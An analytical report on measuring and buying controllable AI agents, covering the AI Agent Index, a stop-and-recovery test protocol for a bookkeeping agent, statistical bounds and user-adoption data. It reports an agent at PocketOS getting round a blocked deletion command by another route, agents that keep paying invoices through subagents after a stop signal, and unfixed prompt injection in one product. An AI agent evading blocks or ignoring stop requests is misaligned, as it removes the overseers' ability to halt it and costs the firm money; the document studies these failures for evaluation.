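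The lack of a delay was already known. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API did not. An employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour period to the API. Railway also blocked AI agents from running one of its commands for deleting stored files, though an agent might get around this by using another route, as the one at PocketOS did.

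A delay changes the exposure calculation for payments too. If the bank holds each payment for d minutes, during which the firm can cancel it, the number that become final is

$$N = r \times \max(0,\ t_{notice} + t_{stop} - d)$$

With a three-minute hold, the manager who needs four and a half minutes to notice and stop the agent loses 6 × 1.5 = 9 payments instead of 27. With a five-minute hold, none are final by then. But the manager also has to cancel the held payments, or the bank will release them on schedule.

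## Measuring the controllability of a whole product

A hold on payments protects the firm only if the manager notices the problem, the stop reaches every subagent, and the cancellation arrives before the bank releases the money. Each part can work on its own while the combination fails, so a buyer needs evidence about the whole product. That evidence comes from the maker's documents, from tests, and, over time, from people's use of the product.

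### What makers document

A buyer can find a broad survey of such documents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 45 fields of information for each of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents are 12 chat products with tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms for business agents. The researchers used only public information and ran no tests, though they opened accounts and tried demos where they could. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

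| What the index found | Agents, of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented stop | 4 |
| A detailed trace with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls | 6 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |
| A documented sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

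The four agents without a documented way to stop them were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Six agents fall into neither of the groups in the first two rows. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 entries in these fields (56%) are empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%). Makers evidently describe features much more readily than safety. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy came with any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

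The count of empty safety fields slightly overstates how much information is missing, because one of the eight fields is for known incidents and an agent with none seems to be counted as missing information. Staufer and colleagues name Claude Code as the only agent with information in all eight fields, although the incidents field was the only one without an entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents, so up to 22 of the 135 empty fields could simply mean that no incidents were known. Without the incidents field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 fields (54%) would still be empty, so the main finding holds.

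The index marks a control "None" if the researchers confirmed that it is absent, and "None found" if they found no public information about it. A product marked "None found" may still have a stop button that its maker has not described, or has described only to paying customers. Conversely, a documented stop button may fail to stop subagents. A buyer who finds no mention of a control should ask the maker about it, but should not rely on it until a test has shown that it works.

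### Three products since the index

Staufer and colleagues examined ChatGPT Agent, Perplexity's Comet browser and HubSpot Breeze in more detail. The three products' entries show that such information goes out of date quickly and that a single field can leave out a lot.

ChatGPT Agent was placed at L2 to L4. It asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. Users could stop it at any time and see a full trace of what it did. Their employers could not see that trace, because OpenAI's compliance logs included the conversation but omitted the agent's individual actions. A buyer who read only that the product had a detailed trace would not have known that employers lacked access to it.

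OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT Agent with ChatGPT Work. By default, the new product asks before using a website. MacStories notes that it also needs separate confirmation for consequential actions, which OpenAI describes as actions that may be difficult to undo or that create a real-world commitment. In July 2026, a user complained on OpenAI's community forum that ChatGPT Work, unlike the old agent, could not hand over the browser for a login (*Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*). The cloud browser that MacStories tried does ask users to take over, so OpenAI may have added this ability since. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reports that OpenAI withdrew Atlas, another indexed agent, after 10 months.

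Comet is harder to classify. Staufer and colleagues rated it L4 to L5 and found that users could not easily intervene until it finished. However, according to the AI Agent Index's Comet entry, users can pause or stop it at any time. Both statements can be true if users can halt the agent but not redirect it. According to the same entry, the researchers had not encountered any requests for approval.

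Yet six weeks before the index's cutoff, Perplexity's chief executive announced that Comet would ask permission before making transactions for the user, as LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* reports. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* adds that it also asks before logging into accounts. In August 2026, *Perplexity Comet Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, still listed autonomous actions without approval gates among the risks of the default settings. One account may be out of date, or Comet may ask only in some cases. A buyer could check by having Comet order something cheap and seeing whether it asks first.

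HubSpot Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates. By default, an agent's actions wait for approval, but agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent. Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks* says there is no way to stop an individual running agent. If Adversa confirmed this with HubSpot or by testing, the index's "None found" should become "None". If it only read the documentation, we still don't know whether a stop exists.

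Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that HubSpot's Customer Agent now displays a card listing the actions it took, which makes its work easier to inspect. The index records that a company called PacketLabs ran a security test on HubSpot's Breeze, but that no published results were found. According to Adversa, the test found that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. A record of an outside test is therefore of little use without the results.

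### Six measures for testing

An evaluator who can run the product can settle many of these questions directly. Two measures describe the gates:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{D_{allowed}}{D}, \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \frac{H_{blocked}}{H}$$

D is the number of dangerous actions that reach the gate, and H is the number of harmless ones. If the agent ignores a fraudulent invoice, the gate never checks the payment, so that invoice should not count towards D. If it did count, a cautious model could mask a flaw in the gate until the product switched to a less cautious model.

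Two more describe how the agent responds to an authorised person:

$$\text{failure-to-yield rate} = \frac{C}{S}, \qquad \text{time to stop} = t_{last} - t_{signal}$$

S is the number of trials in which someone sends a stop or restriction, and C is the number of those in which the agent continues anyway, which is how ControlBench (Li et al.) defines failure to yield. The time to stop runs from the signal to the last action by the agent or anything it started, including subagents. An agent that pays every remaining invoice after the signal has run out of work, not obeyed the stop, so its trial should count toward C and be left out of the stopping times. The evaluator should report the longest time as well as the median, because one slow stop can do more damage than many quick ones.

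The last pair covers recovery and usefulness:

$$\text{share of harm reversed} = \frac{L_0 - L_1}{L_0}, \qquad \text{useful work retained} = \frac{W_{on}}{W_{off}}$$

L_0 is the loss when the agent stops, and L_1 is the loss remaining after an agreed recovery period. Suppose the agent overpays a supplier by £810 and sends £590 to a fraudster. If the supplier refunds the £810 within the period but the fraudster keeps the rest, the firm has reversed 810/1,400, or 58%, of the harm. A leaked document has no obvious price, so the evaluator should list leaks separately.

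W_on and W_off are the amounts of harmless work that the agent completes correctly with the controls on and off.

### A test protocol

For the bookkeeping agent, the evaluator could prepare 60 batches of 40 invoices, along with a simulated mailbox, accounting system and bank. Each batch contains 38 harmless invoices, one with altered bank details and one duplicate. The test then goes as follows:

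1. **Record the configuration.** This includes the model, harness version, permissions and settings. If the product chooses models automatically, the evaluator repeats the test with each one it might choose.
2. **Run every batch twice without interruption,** once with the controls off and once with them on. The two runs together give the useful work retained, and the second also gives the false-block rate.
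3. **Send every seeded error to the gate.** If the agent declines to pay a seeded invoice, the evaluator submits the payment call directly to the harness, so that the gate faces all 120 dangerous payments.
4. **Run every batch three more times with a stop signal.** The early signal comes after planning but before the first payment, the midway signal after the 20th payment, and the late signal after the 38th.
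5. **Check the simulated bank.** The evaluator ignores the agent's own report and keeps watching for 10 minutes after each signal, in case a subagent is still working.
6. **Attempt a recovery.** The manager gets one hour to cancel or correct any wrong payments, using only the tools the firm would normally have.

The protocol takes 300 runs, which can be done in parallel on separate copies. The evaluator should randomise their order, and should reset the accounts and the agent's memory between runs because the agent may otherwise recognise invoices from an earlier one.

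The timing of the signal can change the result. An early stop signal usually comes before the agent has started any subagents, while one sent midway may come when several are running. If the signal comes late, the agent may carry on because it has almost finished, as some models did in the trials by Biyani and colleagues. A signal sent after the 40th payment would test nothing, because every agent would appear to obey.

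The evaluator can repeat the fourth step with a restriction, such as an instruction to pay nothing more to one supplier. An agent might stop reliably but break a restriction 10 payments later, so the evaluator should measure separate failure rates for stop requests and restrictions. Some runs should also include an invoice containing a fake stop request, to test whether the agent ignores the request as it should.

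Simulated suppliers can't show how willing real ones would be to return money. The evaluator should therefore count a payment as reversed only if the firm can cancel it without anyone else's cooperation.

### How much a clean result proves

If a product fails in none of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

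$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 720 trials, the bound is about 0.4%. But 720 trials may consist of 72 scenarios run 10 times each, as in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. If a product always gives the same result when a scenario is repeated, the repeats add no information, so there are only 72 independent trials and the bound is about 4%.

The truth usually lies somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

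$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how similar those runs are. It is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least one failure in 100 real attacks, if the failure rate were as high as the bound allows.

| Similarity of repeats, ρ | Effective trials | 95% upper bound | Chance of a failure in 100 attacks |
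|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 98% |

ρ cannot be estimated when no trial fails, so a cautious buyer should use the last row. Adding scenarios is therefore usually better than adding repeats. It takes 299 independent trials without a failure to bring the bound below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to stopping. If the bookkeeping agent obeys all 60 early stops, its true failure rate for early stops could still be as high as 4.9%. A small firm that tries the stop button 10 times without a failure can conclude only that the rate is probably below 26%, so it needs larger tests from the maker or an outside tester.

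These bounds also hold only if the scenarios resemble what the agent will face. A fraudster looks for untested cases where the agent fails, and no number of ordinary trials can rule out that such cases exist.

### What happens in use

Tests also can't show how people will treat an agent after months of ordinary work with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence on this from Claude Code sessions and from tool calls made by agents that other companies have built on Claude. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

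In Claude Code, a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that its models could already work more independently than users allowed.

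Long turns do not always mean that an agent is working independently, though. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the software analytics vendor Jellyfish Research, describes a Claude Code agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic's other sample contained 998,481 tool calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

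These figures offer only limited reassurance. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, it found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper bounds. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. The percentages for safeguards and irreversible actions are separate, so we cannot tell from them how many of the irreversible actions had a safeguard.

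The 0.8% also depends on the kind of work the agents do. It is about 8,000 actions, or one in 125 tool calls, in a sample where nearly half the calls were for software engineering. If the bookkeeping agent makes four calls per invoice, one of them the payment, the firm may be unable to reverse one call in four.

### Whether experienced users still supervise

New Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions use it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It therefore argues that regulators should not require approval for every action.

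The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical of the same figures, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has four turns. In such a session, the chance of at least one interruption would rise from 19% to 31% if turns were independent. That is a real increase, but more than two-thirds of these sessions would still have no interruption.

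A bigger difficulty is that the two increases may come from different people. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions have full automatic approval and an interruption rate of 5%, the same as for beginners. If the rate in the other 60% is 11.7%, the average is

$$0.4 \times 5\% + 0.6 \times 11.7\% \approx 9\%$$

This matches Anthropic's figure even though the people who gave up approvals supervise no more than beginners do. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by publishing the interruption rate for sessions with full automatic approval.

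About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, while 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions hold for experienced users, those users interrupt to supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

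Jellyfish's figures appear to contradict Anthropic's reading. Jellyfish classed supervision as low if a person was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns, but in only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. However, this measure makes long turns look unsupervised almost by definition. Two minutes of typing is half of a four-minute turn but only 2% of a 100-minute one. Someone who watches the screen without typing also counts as inactive, and Jellyfish could not separate interruptions from messages that added context.

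Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions offers some support for a different kind of supervision. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. When users seemed expert in the task, Claude took about 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Experts may therefore control the agent mainly by giving better instructions. But Claude judged expertise partly by whether users corrected it, so the study isn't independent evidence that experts are better at catching mistakes.

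The evidence indicates that experienced users still step in sometimes, but it does not establish that they would notice a dangerous action, because nobody knows how many they let pass. Researchers could test this directly by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous actions into the sessions of consenting users who approve everything automatically, then counting how many of them the users interrupt.

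### A scorecard for the bookkeeping agent

The owner can put the three kinds of evidence side by side in a scorecard like this one. The results are invented, and the limits are examples of what the owner might set before the test.

| Measure | Maker's documents | Test result | First three months of use | Owner's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, altered bank details | Harness checks the supplier file | 0 of 60 | 3 seeded, all blocked | None in the test |
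| Miss rate, duplicates | None found | 3 of 60 (5%) | 1, reported by a supplier | 10% |
| False-block rate | None found | 46 of 2,280 (2%) | 14 of 520 payments (2.7%) | 15% |
| Failure-to-yield rate | Users can stop at any time | 0 of 60 early, 14 of 60 midway, 13 of 60 late | Nobody pressed stop | None in the test |
| Time to stop | None found | Median 4 seconds, longest 11 | No data | 30 seconds |
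| Share of harm reversed | Bank holds each payment for three minutes | 80% | Supplier refunded the duplicate | At least 75% |
| Useful work retained | None found | 98% | No comparison without controls | At least 80% |

The agent meets every limit except the one for failure to yield. In all 27 failed trials, it had divided the work among subagents that the stop button did not reach, and they paid the rest of the batch. The early stops worked because no subagents had started yet. A test that sent only early stop signals would have missed these failures.

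Suppose the evaluator turns each row into a score out of 100. Failure rates count against the score, and stopping within the time limit earns full marks. The seven scores are 100, 95, 98, 85, 100, 80 and 98, and their average is 94.

A second product blocks every altered account, obeys every stop command within the time limit and reverses 80% of the harm. It misses 10% of duplicates, wrongly blocks 12% of harmless payments and retains 86% of useful work. It meets all the owner's limits, but its average score of 92 is lower than that of a product whose stop button fails in almost a quarter of midway and late trials.

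The average is misleading because it lets convenience offset a failure to stop. It also counts convenience twice, since wrongly blocked payments reduce useful work. The first product gets the maximum score for its time to stop because the 27 trials in which it never stopped have no stopping time. Giving failure to yield more weight would reverse this ranking, but a product that failed slightly less often than the first could still rank higher.

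Percentages can hide the size of a loss too. If the subagents paid £90,000 after the stop signals and the manager cancelled £72,000 of it, the firm reversed 80% of the harm and met its limit. In a real incident, it would still have lost £18,000.

A safer method is to reject any product that misses a limit and then compare the rest on useful work. The owner would then choose the second product, or ask whether the first can run without subagents and, if so, retest it that way. Three months of use had not revealed the problem because nobody had needed to stop the agent. The owner could find such problems before an emergency by pressing stop midway through a batch of test payments every few months.

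## Why people adopt agents and how much control they want

A scorecard like the owner's influences what vendors build only if buyers care about what it measures. Most buyers probably never run such a test. They decide whether to try an agent, whether to keep using it, and how much work to give it, and their reasons can differ for each decision. An office manager might try an agent because the owner installed it, keep using it because it saves an hour a day, and still check every payment.

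### How many people and firms use agents

Official statistics count the use of AI in general, not of agents. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. TechInformed cites a government working paper that estimates the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. By December, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported Census figures of about a quarter.

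These figures give every firm equal weight, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Estimates also vary widely between surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys whose estimates of work-related AI use in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

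Figures on agent adoption come from consultants and vendors. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual survey, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

OpenAI has published more detailed data on Codex, its agent for programming and other computer work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, looked at everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks to June 2026:

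| Type of account | Users who used Codex | Share of AI output that came from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The columns differ so much because people who use Codex generate far more text than people who only chat. Among engineers at customer organisations, Codex produced 88.3% of all output, yet the average engineer got only 26.8% of their output from it. Agents can therefore do most of a profession's AI work even when most of its members hardly use them.

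The number of Codex users is also an imperfect measure of how many people use agents. About 22% of ChatGPT exchanges and 60% of Codex exchanges involved a tool, so some people use an agent without appearing in the middle column, and others use Codex only to chat.

### Trying, continuing and delegating

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025) covers the first 15 weeks of Perplexity's Comet browser. People who got Comet at its launch in July 2025 were twice as likely to use its agent as those who got it at general release in October, and made nine times as many requests to it on average. Among people who used the agent, the early group therefore averaged 4.5 times as many requests as the later group.

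The early group was unusually keen, since its members either paid $200 a month for a subscription or were chosen from a waiting list. It also had the browser for 15 weeks of the study, while the October group had it for less than three. If the counts aren't adjusted for this difference, longer access alone could produce a gap of about five to one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that early adopters use agents more per week.

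It is harder to establish whether people keep using agents. Comet's users tended to come back for the same kind of task, a pattern the study calls stickiness, but this finding covers only users who returned and doesn't show how many did. Growth figures don't show this either. Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but a product can grow fivefold, from 100 users to 500, while losing half of its original users.

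There is better evidence that people are giving agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

Some of this rise could come from people simply making more requests, because each one is another chance to cross the threshold. Suppose one request in 1,000 is that large. A user who makes 21 requests a month then has a 2.1% chance of making at least one, and would need to make nearly 300 to reach 25.6%:

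$$1 - 0.999^{21} \approx 0.021, \qquad 1 - 0.999^{296} \approx 0.256$$

Requests per user would have had to rise 14-fold to explain the whole change, so tasks have probably grown larger. Larger tasks don't necessarily mean less checking, though, because someone can give an agent a day's work and then read every line of the result.

The number of agents a person runs at once is a better indicator of how closely they check the work, because nobody can watch five agents closely at the same time. In one week of June, about two-thirds of Codex's outside users never had two agents working at once. At OpenAI, nearly 29% of staff had five or more running at some point. OpenAI's staff have training, unlimited usage and colleagues who build the product, so their habits may show where other firms are heading or may just be unusual.

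The product people use also affects how much they delegate. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared sessions that began with nearly the same request in two Perplexity products. Computer, the agent, worked by itself for 26 minutes per session, about 47 times as long as the search product's 33 seconds. People's later messages to Computer were also more often about verifying or extending the result than their later messages to the search product.

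PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that Perplexity supplied the study's data and employs three of its four authors. The study's matching also doesn't account for the possibility that people who choose an agent for a task already want to be less involved in it.

### Are the barriers psychological?

Wharton (2026), a guide to agent adoption written with the research publisher Science Says, assumes that agents work and that the main remaining barriers are psychological. In its account, users have to believe that the agent is competent, trust it with sensitive information, and give up some control. Concerns about control, such as being unable to audit the agent's process, carried 26% of the weight in decisions to adopt AI.

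If the figure is right, a vendor that ignores control loses customers, but 74% of the decision depends on other factors. The premise that agents work also needs checking. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Each used OpenAI's Operator or its rival Manus for two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and budgeting $2,000 for personal development. Fourteen people ran into an operational error, even though the researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do.

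The paper describes five barriers. People could not predict what the agents would do, and some treated the first prompt as a gamble. The agents required trust too early, for example by asking for a login before they had produced anything. They did not adapt to how involved each person wanted to be. They produced more commentary than most people could follow. They also failed to detect their own limits, so Operator sometimes froze without an error message and users blamed the website or themselves.

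Wharton's three frictions cover the first two barriers fairly well. The other barriers are mostly product defects. Two participants asked for a pause or stop button, which requires changing the product rather than raising users' confidence. Both products date from 2025, and current agents probably fail less often, but users have good reason to doubt the reliability of an agent that freezes.

Participants gave the agents surprisingly high ratings. Manus scored 90.6 out of 100 for usability on the slides task, the highest score in the study, although almost nobody who used it was ready to present the slides it made. None of the participants had used an agent before, and Shome and colleagues suspect that novelty partly explains the high ratings.

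### An experiment on autonomy and privacy

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, tested how much control people want. They recruited 450 people in the United States and had an agent speak for each of them in a text chat, which was either a work meeting or a discussion of a family holiday. Beforehand, each person gave the agent's designers three facts that were fine to share and three they wanted kept from the others in the chat.

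The experiment had nine groups of 50, combining three levels of autonomy with three levels of personal data. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent needed approval for every message. At the middle level, it sent messages automatically but asked the user first when a second model flagged something sensitive. At the highest level, it sent everything automatically and the user could only watch. The agent had either all six facts about the user, only the three shareable ones, or none.

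The middle level of autonomy looked best when the agent had all of the user's personal data. Compared with having the user approve every message, it lowered privacy concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49, both on seven-point scales. Full autonomy made no significant difference to either. The benefit of the middle level depended on how much personal data the agent had. For agents with none, adding the study's interaction term gives a change in privacy concern of −0.79 + 1.82 = +1.03 points, which is an increase.

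| What the agent knew | Change in privacy concern | Change in trust | Change in willingness to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six facts | −0.79 | +0.49 | +0.67 |
| Only the shareable facts | −0.06 | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| Nothing personal | +1.03 | −0.10 | −0.02 |

Each row compares the middle level, where the agent asks only about sensitive material, with approving every message. The middle level reassures people when the agent has sensitive material it could leak. When the agent has none, it has little reason to ask, and people seem either to prefer approving every message or to have no preference. The study therefore does not support recommending partial autonomy in every situation.

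Zhang and colleagues' study also does not show that people would rather use a partly autonomous agent. They count that hypothesis as supported, but willingness to use the agent did not differ significantly between the three levels of autonomy, and even the gain of 0.67 could be due to chance.

In the study, a one-point rise in how useful people found the agent went with a rise of 1.29 in willingness to use it, while a one-point rise in how much control they felt went with a rise of only 0.44. People who felt more in control also worried less about privacy, and control mattered about twice as much as usefulness for that concern. Participants gave all these ratings in the same survey, so someone who liked the agent may have rated it favorably on everything, and the coefficients may overstate what a vendor would gain by improving either usefulness or control.

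Two other results matter more for specifying control. Every participant whose agent knew all six facts had at least one secret appear in its messages, but only 63% of them thought the messages contained anything sensitive. The rest overlooked facts they had listed as private in the same session of about 15 minutes. Of the 50 participants who approved every message, 31 noticed something sensitive and 30 removed at least one item. In the group whose agent asked for approval only when it detected a risk, 34 noticed something sensitive and 28 removed at least one item. The selective requests gave about as much protection for less work.

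People whose agent knew everything and sent every message itself had no control, but 42% of them still rated their control above the midpoint of the scale.

### Where people want to be asked

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) found preferences that an average rating would hide. A researcher in another room moved the mouse while 20 staff of a large technology company thought they were directing an agent on a holiday rental or shopping site. The researcher deliberately got stuck on one task, chose the wrong option on another, and went on to tasks that involved spending money or contacting someone.

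Participants wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One was happy for it to log in and add a payment method, as long as it stopped just before the final click. Another expected people to let an agent buy pizzas once it had got a few orders right, but to hesitate over larger purchases. Participants also wanted more control on unfamiliar sites, even when little was at stake, because they couldn't tell which steps were normal.

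They did not expect to watch the agent work, because following every step would save little time. Several pointed out that an interrupt button does not help a user who is looking elsewhere. They described something close to an action gate on a few kinds of step, plus a notice when the agent departs from its plan.

These are predictions by people who work in technology, made while a researcher was asking them about control and when they had no real work to finish. The study is useful for identifying which moments people consider important, but it doesn't reliably show how many interruptions they would tolerate after a few weeks of use.

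### Price, defaults and employers

Wharton's list of barriers leaves out several things that can change how many people use an agent without changing what anyone thinks of it.

Price and access are the most obvious influences on adoption. Comet's general release opened the browser to people on free accounts and ended the waiting list. The next 20 days made up about a fifth of the study period, but 60% of the agent's users adopted it then. Because both changes happened at once, the increase can't be attributed to price alone.

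Default settings also affect how much control people keep, but less visibly. Claude Code users on individual and team plans now get auto mode in new sessions unless they had already chosen another mode. Anthropic also stopped charging those customers for the extra text the classifier processes. As a result, many people now delegate approval to a classifier without having decided to trust it.

Employers can decide how a whole workforce uses agents. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. At OpenAI, the legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January 2026. Codex's share of their AI output reached about 20% by early April and 75% within another month, while the company was running training sessions and encouraging adoption more widely. Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, usage would be similar wherever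 people had the same model. They infer from the large differences between groups that access to files, management expectations and review processes matter too.

Improvements to the tool over those months could explain part of OpenAI's rise, and programmers make up a larger share of organisations' staff than of the general public. Still, it is hard to explain a jump from 20% to 75% in a month by lawyers gradually overcoming a fear of losing control. Psychological barriers probably matter most for private users deciding about their own money and data. At work, someone else often decides whether people try an agent, and whether they keep using it willingly depends more on its usefulness and reliability.

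### What people say and what they do

People sound cautious when researchers ask about autonomy in general. The professional services firm EY found that 14% of UK consumers were comfortable relying on fully autonomous AI. In a 2026 survey of engineering teams, 65% let agents write data only with a human in the loop.

By contrast, Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. As of June 2026, half of the users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and that share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

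The contrast is real, but each of these numbers needs care. The 62% combines two very different choices. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" counts the same as someone who turns off every check every day. The 25% counts sessions instead of people. If 10% of users always bypass the checks and run three times as many sessions as everyone else, they account for

$$\frac{0.1 \times 3}{0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1} = 25\%$$

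of sessions, and the other 90% of users never start without checks.

Anthropic says that 5% have rules allowing any shell command and another 43% have rules allowing a programming language such as Python to run, which permits nearly as much. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unrestricted access. If they are shares of those who wrote rules, about 24% of all users did so.

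The surveys and the usage data also describe different people and different risks. A programmer running tests on a copy of some code has less to lose than a consumer whose agent can use a credit card, and may be working in a sandbox where bypassing the checks is reasonable. Even a single engineer could truthfully say that agents at work never write to the live database unsupervised, and still turn off every approval prompt on a laptop.

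The behaviour does show that many people dislike being asked repeatedly. For a long time, Claude Code users in practice had to choose between answering a stream of prompts and answering none. Anthropic says the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether. Both options were bad, so choosing to answer no prompts doesn't show that someone doesn't want control. Users also reject many of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do use control when it comes at a convenient moment.

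When writing a specification, it is safer to predict what people will do from their behaviour than from their stated preferences, though stated preferences help predict what they will be angry about afterwards. The owner of the bookkeeping firm should assume that the office manager will switch off any prompt that appears 40 times a day, and decide in advance which checks the manager can't switch off.

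### Do auto mode users get more done?

Anthropic says that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, submitted for others to review and merge). It does not explain how it calculated the figure or say whether it compared these people with their colleagues or with their own earlier work.

If the comparison is with colleagues, the main problem is that users chose auto mode, and people who seek out such a setting are likely to be heavy users of the agent already. Anthropic published the figure a week before auto mode became the default on Team plans, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in.

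A simple case shows how much that could matter. Suppose heavy users submit 20 pull requests a month and everyone else submits 10, and that auto mode has no effect on either group. If half of auto mode users are heavy users, but only a fifth of other people are, the averages are

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15, \qquad 0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 10 = 12$$

Auto mode users then submit 25% more pull requests even though the mode does nothing.

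Auto mode plausibly increases output, since an agent that carries on while its user is at lunch gets more done than one that waits for approval. The self-driving company Nuro uses it for research agents that work overnight. But pull requests measure volume, and an agent can split one change into three. Colleagues still have to review each one. If they can't keep up, a 25% rise in pull requests could lead to a smaller rise in finished work, or to less careful review.

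Anthropic is well placed to measure how auto mode affects output. When it changed the default in August, many Team users moved to auto mode without choosing it, while Enterprise users stayed on the old default for at least a few weeks. The company could compare how output changed in the two groups. If it counted every Team user, whether or not they kept the mode, enthusiasm for auto mode would no longer affect who was in which group. It could also count merged changes and later reversals as well as submissions. Until it publishes such a comparison, a buyer should treat the 25% as an upper guess at the benefit.

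### Does the market reward real control?

There is a strong case that vendors do better by selling the feeling of control than by selling control itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, some people who could only watch still felt in control, and usefulness predicted willingness to use far better than control did. Buyers see the stop button in a demonstration but rarely find out whether it also stops subagents.

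Some of the advice in Wharton's guide would make users feel in control without giving them more control. The guide reports that encouraging a sense of ownership, for instance by letting users name the agent, can raise adoption by up to 20%. It also suggests describing the agent as "learning", giving precise numbers instead of rounded ones, and drawing attention to full inboxes and deadlines to encourage use. A bookkeeping agent that reports payments of £4,812.37 sounds more careful than one that reports about £4,800, but the precision doesn't make the total correct if the agent paid an invoice twice. An office manager facing a deadline also has less time to check. The guide does recommend approvals, clear limits, visible ways to pause and reverse actions, and designs that keep people attentive.

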